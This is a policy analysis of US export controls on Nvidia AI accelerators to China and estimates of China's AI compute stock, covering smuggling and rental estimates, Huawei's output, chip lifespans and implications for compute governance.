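The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its October 2022 rule stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China. The rule covered chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the originals' processing speed for AI work but had slower links.

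A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) based its limits on TPP and performance density instead of link speed, so the A800 and H800 were banned too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below a threshold of 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is just below one of 3.2.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied President Trump in person and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion.

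The larger change came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15. Officials now decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, instead of presuming that they will refuse. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

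- the sale will not delay any American customer's order;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorized users out;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples of the chips.

The A100 and H100 also fall under both limits, so an exporter can in principle apply to sell China the chips that BIS banned in 2022, provided those chips were still commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

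Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These figures are the ratios of the B300's TPP to that of the H20 and the H200, respectively. Every H200 shipment still needs a licence, so the chip is not fully uncontrolled.

The newest rule concerns chips that Chinese companies use but don't import. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.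 Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, 2,400 A100s or 210 B300s. Sites that share work over a network count as one data center.

Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Under BIS guidance (2026) issued in May, bona fide operators did not have to shut down existing services. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

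The position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

| Chip | History of sales to China | US policy now |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Banned October 2022 | Licence, case by case |
| A800, H800 | Made for China; banned October 2023 | Licence, case by case |
| H20 | Made for China; stopped April 2025, reopened July 2025 | Licence, case by case |
| H200 | Banned until the decision of December 2025 | Licence, case by case |
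| B200, B300 | Never permitted | Presumption of denial |

In practice Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

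### What China allows

For most of 2026, Beijing limited H200 imports more tightly than Washington did. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But a senior Commerce Department official told Congress on July 14 that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

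China had already told companies to stop ordering the H20 after remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. For the H200, Chinese officials set up their own case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them have to stay outside the mainland.

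Many H200s appear to be in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 on the mainland. The same report cites a July account that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, for training only, because Beijing wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors.

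The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Some of the chips may have arrived after the quarter ended, Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. The figure can also be checked against the American volume cap, under which Nvidia could legally send China 600,000 H200s only if it had shipped at least 1.2 million to customers in the United States.

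### Huawei's output

Older chips would have little scarcity value if Chinese companies could easily buy good domestic ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

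Epoch AI converted these chips by total processing performance (TPP) rather than by 8-bit speed. A B300 counts as 3.54 H100 equivalents by TPP, but 2.27 by 8-bit speed. Huawei's share would be somewhat higher by 8-bit speed, though probably still well under a tenth.

The main limit on Huawei's output is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support:

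| Ascend chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that China makes in quantity | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Half of the chips are therefore 950PRs, which can read only 1.6 TB of memory per second, compared with 2.0 TB for the A100. A Chinese company that wants to generate text thus has good reason to keep its A100s, even if it can buy unlimited 950PRs. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, where its arithmetic speed, about half that of an H100, matters more.

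Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign memory stockpile in 2026. If it then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Counting only Huawei's chips understates China's domestic supply, because other Chinese companies make accelerators too. Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million units in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. Huawei delivered 812,000 of them, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. Alibaba's chip company T-Head delivered 256,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chipmaker Cambricon delivered 116,000 each. If the other companies' chips were as fast as Huawei's and their output grew equally quickly, total domestic production in 2026 would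 be about 1.8 million H100e, or 8% of Nvidia's. That estimate is probably optimistic.

Weak software makes the domestic chips less useful than these totals suggest. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often describe Huawei's CANN, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA programming software, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code to CANN.

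### Orders and prices in China

Chinese companies have bought large numbers of chips that hardly anyone else would want. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that these companies legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year. Nvidia still shipped an estimated 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, even though the US government froze H20 orders in April and the Chinese government later discouraged them.

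Demand for downgraded products continued in 2026. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a graphics card that complies with American export rules, for over $35 billion at list prices, according to AsiaOne. That is about $11,700 per card. If the card were as fast as an H20, the buyers would be paying about $78,000 per H100e. Even at twice the H20's speed, they would be paying $39,000 per H100e, compared with $17,600 for a buyer who can get B300s at $40,000 each.

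Prices for the H200 have also risen steeply. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At roughly 6.5 yuan to the dollar, that is $115,000 per chip, including its share of the server's other parts. In 2024, the average Hopper chip cost between $25,000 and $32,000.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the server price was a quote and that nobody has confirmed a sale at that level. It also cites firmer evidence from a Chinese university's October procurement result, which lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $67,000) each. That is still at least twice the 2024 price, so the premium is real even if the quote exaggerates it.

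Newer chips command a larger premium. Sellers were offering servers with Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a similar black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 system. If these are eight-chip servers, as the similar prices suggest, a B300 costs about 1.1 million yuan per H100e, compared with 750,000 for an H200. The ban has made both chips more expensive, but Chinese buyers still pay less per operation for the H200, which remains less desirable than the chip that replaced it.

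Rents around Beijing and Tianjin, however, show little sign of a premium caused by the ban. The monthly rent for an H100 server there rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a Chinese financial news item based on brokers' research. For a server with eight chips, that is a rise from about $1.70 to $2.50 per chip-hour. But $2.50 is close to the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in March, and CFi.CN notes that rents rose outside China too.

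The likely reason is that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. As long as a developer in Beijing could use H100s in Malaysia at $2.35 an hour, a local cloud company couldn't charge much more. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals. Nvidia had already begun to limit them by giving its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing. If scarcity value works as the formula implies, rents in China should rise further in early 2027, while rents abroad weaken as Chinese customers leave.

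Rental prices abroad may already be falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late November. The timing is consistent with an effect of the rule, but a few weeks of prices aren't enough to separate that effect from a general fall in demand or a burst of new deliveries.

The rents also cast doubt on the highest H200 prices. A server that costs 6 million yuan and earns 96,000 a month takes more than five years to pay for itself, even before electricity costs. An H200 server should rent for more than an H100 server because of its extra memory, but probably not several times more. Buyers at that price must expect rents to rise, or value having their own chips for work they don't want to run on rented ones.

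Published prices give little information about the A100's value, so it must be estimated from the H100's. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, an A100 should be worth about 80 cents an hour for training. It should be worth about $1.50 an hour for generating text, where it does about 60% as much work as an H100.

But not every old chip in China is scarce. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, telling an industry conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." The mismatch varies by GPU model, region and time of day, so a shortage of H200s in Beijing does little to raise the value of an unpopular chip in a remote data center.

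Discounting older chips by their price would give strange results in this market. If H200 prices in China tripled in a year, the wealth stock of a Chinese company that owns 10,000 of them would triple too, while an analyst using American second-hand prices would lower the value of the same chips.

### Repairing restricted chips

Scarcity also leads owners to keep chips running longer. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialized in repairing Nvidia accelerators that the United States had banned from export. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, repaired mainly H100s, but also A100s. One was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month.

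Suppose a repair costs $2,500 whether or not it works. If a working chip sells for $67,000, as the university's H200s did, the repair is worth attempting even with a 4% chance of success. If a working chip sells for $5,000, the chance has to be at least 50%. Many cards that an American owner would throw away are therefore worth repairing in China.

At 500 a month, one workshop would handle 6,000 chips a year. If 1% to 2% of China's roughly 198,000 A100s fail each year, only 2,000 to 4,000 of them fail annually. That failure rate could still be right, because workshops also handle H100s and other models, and cards they fix are not permanent failures.

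Repair can noticeably increase the share of chips that keep working. If 1.5% of chips break down each year and nobody repairs them, 93% of a cohort still works after five years. If workshops repair two-thirds of the broken ones, more than 97% still works. The gain would be much larger for a cohort with a common defect, such as the one in Titan's cards, if the workshops could find the parts.

### The dispute over selling older chips

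The main argument for selling China older or downgraded chips is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. If they can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will have fewer customers to help it improve its products. A ban gives Huawei a protected market. Supporters also argue that the revenue pays for American research and keeps Nvidia ahead. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US government also had a financial interest, since H200s bound for China passed through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff.

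Critics of H200 exports focus on total computing power. IFP argues that Chinese factories can't make enough accelerators to meet demand, so Huawei will sell everything it makes, and each imported H200 adds to China's stock rather than replacing a domestic chip. IFP estimated in December 2025 that without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 exports, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7.

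The crux for the critics is whether supply or demand limits Chinese production. In symbols:

added computing power = imported chips − domestic chips that go unmade because of the imports

If memory is the bottleneck, the last term is close to zero in the short run. The evidence that memory is the bottleneck is strong. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the memory available to it, and H200 prices would probably not have tripled if buyers could have found enough good domestic chips. Admitting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would therefore add 600,000 H100e, more than two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026.

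The same reasoning applies to weaker chips in large numbers. If an RTX Pro 5500 is as fast as an H20, 3 million of them add 450,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Counting only 8-bit speed may also understate what China gains from export-permitted chips, because an H20 can generate more text than an H100 on some jobs.

The critics' case weakens over a longer period. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory over Huawei to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Once Huawei can make more chips than its customers want at the going price, imports could start to displace its chips, and unsold Ascends would be a sign of this.

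The supporters' case depends mainly on whether sales would slow Huawei down. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% used Western hardware for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a claimed 95% before the controls to 55% in 2025, while Huawei and others grew, which also fits the supporters' account.

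Beijing can protect Huawei's market without an American ban. IFP argues that the Chinese government will guarantee demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and import restrictions, whatever Washington does. Later events support that prediction. When the United States offered the H200, China held most of the chips back and reserved inference for its own processors. IFP was less accurate about the H200 itself. It noted that China had not restricted the chip, and it expected companies to buy large volumes. Its estimates for unlimited exports therefore describe a scenario that did not occur.

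Beijing's caution is also some indirect evidence for the supporters' view. Chinese officials would have little reason to keep out chips that their companies badly want unless they thought that imports would take customers from Huawei or that relying on imports was dangerous. They seem to take the dependence argument seriously, which also makes it hard to create dependence by selling chips, since the buyer can see the purpose and limit its purchases.

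The revenue argument depends on whether Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere. If 5.9 million chips sell for an average of $40,000 each, Nvidia earns about $236 billion from them in a year. Licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion a quarter would be about 4% of that. When supply is short, the gain is smaller still because, as IFP notes, Hoppers and Blackwells compete for much of the same memory, chip production and packaging capacity. An H200 for China can then mean fewer Blackwells for American customers. If the oversupply of late November lasts, sales to China would bring in money that Nvidia could not earn elsewhere and would divert much less supply from American buyers.

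On the evidence so far, the critics are right about the next year or two, when almost every chip that enters China will add to its stock. The supporters' claim is about the 2030s, and the best test is whether Huawei and its suppliers cut their investment when Nvidia chips become available. They have shown no sign of doing so. In late 2025, when H20 sales were legal again and H200 sales were under discussion, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei's main manufacturer would increase its output of Ascend processors about 2.75-fold during 2026.

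## China's compute stock counted under each view

The most detailed public count of China's AI chips is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 analysis by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes about 463,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

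The range of 1.75 to 4.8 million is probably too wide. It comes from adding the low ends of the four parts and then the high ends, so it allows for all four estimates being wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million is more reasonable.

### The chips in the count

| Chips | Acquired | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
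| AMD MI250X | Before October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024–2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Since early 2024 | 600,000 | 201,798 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Since early 2024 | 650,000 | 498,971 |
| Alibaba T-Head | Sales to date | 470,000 | 70,500 |
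| Baidu Kunlunxin | Sales to date | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | Sales to date | 170,000 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | Sales to date | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Five smaller Chinese makers | Mostly to mid-2025 | 195,000 | 36,729 |
| Smuggled, mostly Hopper | 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Smuggled, Hopper and Blackwell | 2025 | About 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Rented abroad | In use | Unknown | 1,026,000 |

H20s make up three-quarters of China's legally imported chips but less than half of those imports' total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out.

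The MI308X figure looks too high. A chip 0.66 times as fast as an H100 would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10,500, and the October 2023 rules would have banned it. Correcting this would lower the total by less than 1%.

Rated speed may also overstate the Chinese chips' performance, which ChinaTalk considers an open question. The chips also need more power per H100e. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100e of Ascend chips and has 170 MW for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, about two and a half times what GB200s need.

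### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank. The median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of roughly 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk counts each chip as a full H100, but CNAS assumed about a third were A100s, which would lower the figure to about 103,000 H100e.

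ChinaTalk ran a simulation for 2025 that picked random values for each uncertain input 200,000 times. The median was 240,000 H100e before news broke of an alleged plot by people at the server maker Supermicro to send billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Including that case raised the median to 312,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median for the two years together, 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of the same quantity:

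- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and news reports describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, half of them in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI adjusts for false allegations, shipments that never arrived and cases that nobody has discovered. The median is 530,000 H100e.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds chips that bypass these sellers. The median is 700,000 H100e.

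The largest unknown in the first estimate is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI puts it between 10% and 80%, so the same evidence could imply totals that differ eightfold.

Epoch AI's median estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47% higher in computing power, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Trade records offer a partial check on smuggling estimates. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e at the value per H100e in the Supermicro case. Some of the servers in that gap may have contained no AI chips, and some may already be in the list of allegations.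 Still, a gap that large on one route makes the lowest smuggling estimates hard to believe.

### Rented chips

ChinaTalk's estimate for rented chips has a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. Zakaria added up known and suspected projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

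King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e from US clouds. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Also removing the chips that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, of which King thinks about 9 million are available to rent. China could rent all 9 million only if nobody else rented any, and King expects the true figure to be close to 670,000.

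The delay in sending data between China and rented chips in Johor is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts for this reason that Chinese companies can use rented chips for them. In a training run, the chips exchange data mainly with each other, and they can all be in the same building. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger problem.

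### An estimate from demand

A day after Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, that starts from the work China's chips do. The two authors didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other inference keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
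2. Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilization, that requires another 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

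The 20% figure comes from conversations and other people's guesses. The result would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

The last step also counts idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle between requests or training runs, and dividing by 20% allows for that idle time again. The computing power in use at any moment is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that sum by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e. The match with Zakaria's count is therefore weak evidence for either estimate.

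China's industry ministry reported a far higher utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). If that were the share of AI chips in use, Corvino's workloads would need a stock of 380,000 H100e, less than China's legal imports alone. Either the workload estimate is much too low or the ministry measures something else, such as how much capacity customers have reserved.

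### Why published shares range from 5% to 14%

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ by almost a factor of three, but most of the gap comes from definitions. Using ChinaTalk's numbers and a world total of 20 million H100e, China's share grows with each kind of chip added:

| Chips included | H100e (millions) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 | 5.8% |
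| Also other Chinese makers' chips | 1.37 | 6.8% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 | 9.1% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.85 | 14.2% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's estimate of China's ownership share, which is just over 5% and excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is about 400,000 H100e, slightly below ChinaTalk's figure.

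The third row is close to the customs-based share of about 10% in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs records can include some smuggled chips, as the Malaysian figures suggest, but a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian regardless of who rents it. The records also cover part of 2026, so they are only roughly comparable with a count for the end of 2025.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips when measured by number instead of computing power, according to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same import data. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

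China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS (billions of billions of 16-bit operations per second) at the end of 2025 (高 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). An H100 performs about 990 trillion of these operations per second, so this equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million. The official total may leave out some smuggled chips because their owners have little reason to report them.

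Official growth figures are harder to explain. The industry ministry's total for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Growing from that to 1,590 EFLOPS by December would have taken about 810,000 H100e of new chips, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. The two agencies probably count different facilities. For June 2026, the ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

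Growth in the first half of 2026 is more plausible. Chinese buyers received about 2 million accelerators in those six months, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of IDC data. Suppose each Nvidia chip was as fast as an H20, each Huawei chip counted as 0.59 H100e (the average Epoch AI expects for 2026), and each remaining chip counted as 0.17 H100e, the average for smaller Chinese makers. The deliveries then add up to about 570,000 H100e, close to the 600,000 H100e that the rise from 1,590 to 2,185 EFLOPS represents.

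### A recount

The recount below is an original illustration, not a published estimate. It uses ChinaTalk's central figures for the end of 2025 and applies each adjustment separately to the full count.

**Failures.** The A100s were about four years old on average, the A800s and H800s two and a half, and the H20s, Chinese-made chips and rented chips about one. The smuggled chips were about 18 months old if they arrived in 2024 and six months if in 2025. At an annual failure rate of 1.5%, the A100s and the few MI250Xs fall from 62,945 H100e to about 59,000 (62,945 × 0.985⁴).

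Under the minimum-performance view, chips below Dean's cut-off of 4,000 TPP (0.253 H100e) don't count. This removes the H20s and the chips of eight Chinese makers from China's stock, but Cambricon's average chip narrowly passes. The recount also leaves out the MI308Xs, since they had to meet the same export rules as the H20s.

**Inference.** Each chip's weight is its memory bandwidth divided by an H100's. The weights are 0.60 for an A100 or A800, 1.00 for an H800 and 1.19 for an H20. Huawei's 910B and 910C get 0.48 and 0.96, based on commonly quoted bandwidths of 1.6 and 3.2 TB/s. Chips not listed here keep their usual weight. This makes little difference for smuggled and rented Blackwells, because a B200 counts as 2.27 H100s by arithmetic speed and 2.39 by bandwidth.

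The world total is 20 million H100e in the full count. It falls to 19.7 million after failures and 19.6 million after the cut-off, and rises to 21.9 million with the inference weights. The last two figures are based on the assumption that only the chips in China change weight.

| Thousands of H100e | Full count | Less failures | With cut-off | Weighted for inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, MI250X | 63 | 59 | 63 | 119 |
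| A800, H800 | 155 | 149 | 155 | 189 |
| H20, MI308X | 245 | 242 | 0 | 1,807 |
| Smuggled | 452 | 447 | 452 | 452 |
| Chinese-made | 904 | 891 | 745 | 1,111 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 1,011 | 1,026 | 1,026 |
| **Total** | **2,845** | **2,798** | **2,440** | **4,703** |
| **Share of world** | **14%** | **14%** | **12%** | **22%** |

Weighting chips for inference changes China's total compute stock the most, raising it by 65%. Most of the increase comes from H20s, which count as 224,000 H100 equivalents by arithmetic speed but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth.

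That is an upper estimate of what the H20s add, because few inference jobs depend on bandwidth alone. China's total is 3.1 million if each H20 counts as 0.32 and each A100 or A800 as 0.44, the weights from the earlier coding-agent example.

If GB300s supplied half of the rented computing power, those roughly 200,000 chips would do as much agentic work with large models as 5 million H100s, based on Epoch AI's inference index. That is more than everything in the last column. China's share of the world total would probably still fall, because other countries hold far more Blackwell chips.

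Discounting every chip by 30% a year would lower China's total to 1.9 million H100e, though this mostly counts obsolescence twice. China's share of the world total would barely change, because the world total would shrink by nearly the same proportion.

### Failures compared with missing data

For the total, depreciation matters much less than uncertainty about smuggled and rented chips:

| Change to the full count | Effect (H100e) |
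|---|---|
| 1.5% of chips fail each year | −48,000 |
| 3% of chips fail each year | −95,000 |
| Chips last three years on average | −340,000 |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggling | +208,000 |
| ChinaTalk's range for smuggling | −259,000 to +893,000 |
| ChinaTalk's range for rented chips | −426,000 to +774,000 |
| No rented chips | −1,026,000 |

The Supermicro news added 72,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's estimate, which is more than a 1.5% failure rate removes from the entire stock. Even assuming an average lifespan of three years, much shorter than the failure records support, changes the estimate less than raising either uncertain channel to the top of its range.

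This is because most of the stock is young. The A100s, the oldest chips in the count, make up only 2% of it. The comparison comes out differently for legal imports alone, whose number is fairly well known. ChinaTalk's 90% range for them is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. A three-year average lifespan would remove 127,000 H100e, or 27%, which is more than the gap between the central estimate and either end of that range.

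### The legal imports in 2030

Failures will matter more as these chips age. The next table, also an illustration, shows how much of the computing power of China's legally imported chips would remain at the end of each year if China replaced none of them and retired none that still work. The short lifespan is Epoch AI's average of five years and the long one averages nine, both with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

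| End of year | Short lifespan (H100e) | Long lifespan (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 439,000 | 463,000 |
| 2026 | 401,000 | 462,000 |
| 2027 | 336,000 | 461,000 |
| 2028 | 246,000 | 455,000 |
| 2029 | 149,000 | 439,000 |
| 2030 | 70,000 | 401,000 |

Estimates of China's compute stock under the short and long lifespan assumptions differ by only 5% in 2025 but almost sixfold in 2030. With the short lifespan, about 750 A100s and 380,000 H20s would still work in 2030, compared with about 99,000 A100s and 1.46 million H20s with the long one.

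The long lifespan fits the failure records better. If the chips kept failing at 1% to 2% a year, about 400,000 to 430,000 H100e would remain in 2030. However, no H20 is old enough yet to show whether failures speed up after the fifth year.

By then, these chips will be a very small share of the world total under either assumption. If that total is 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and grows only 1.5-fold a year after that, it will reach about 253 million in 2030. The surviving legal imports would be less than 0.2% of it, down from 2.3% at the end of 2025.

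Chip lifespans matter more for China's own plans. The government aims to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If that figure also uses 16-bit numbers, it equals 9.9 million H100e. By then, the chips in the ministry's June 2026 count, which total 2.2 million H100e, will be at least four and a half years old. With the short lifespan, about 60% of that computing power would be gone, and China would need about 1.3 million H100e of new chips to replace it, compared with about 60,000 with the long lifespan.

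## What this means for compute governance

Some old chips still work but supply a tiny share of the world's computing power. Whether governments should worry about them depends on what those governments are trying to prevent.

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to accelerators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a good target: large groups of them are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to them, their computing power is easy to measure, and few companies make them. Older chips fit this description less well because their owners already have them, some have changed owners, and how much computing power they provide depends on the job.

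### Limits on individual chips

American export rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed. Limiting TPP restricts training fairly well but text generation poorly. The TPP limit let Nvidia sell China the H20, which has more memory bandwidth than an H100. The January 2026 rule's bandwidth limit of 6.5 TB/s changes little because it is far above the H20's 4.0 TB/s and the H200's 4.8 TB/s.

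A limit on each chip also doesn't stop buyers from accumulating large numbers of weaker chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on buyers being unable to combine weaker chips to match stronger ones, but provide no way to prevent it. Buyers can often do this for training. In the earlier example, 54,000 A100s with a good network could replace 7,500 B300s.

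A limit on the total avoids this problem but still needs a unit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that more than about 400,000 H100e over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers. China's 1.5 million H20s equal 224,000 H100e by arithmetic speed, well below that threshold, but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, far above it. Arithmetic speed is the better measure for training clusters, which were Carnegie's concern. A government worried about how many AI agents a country can run should pay more attention to memory bandwidth.

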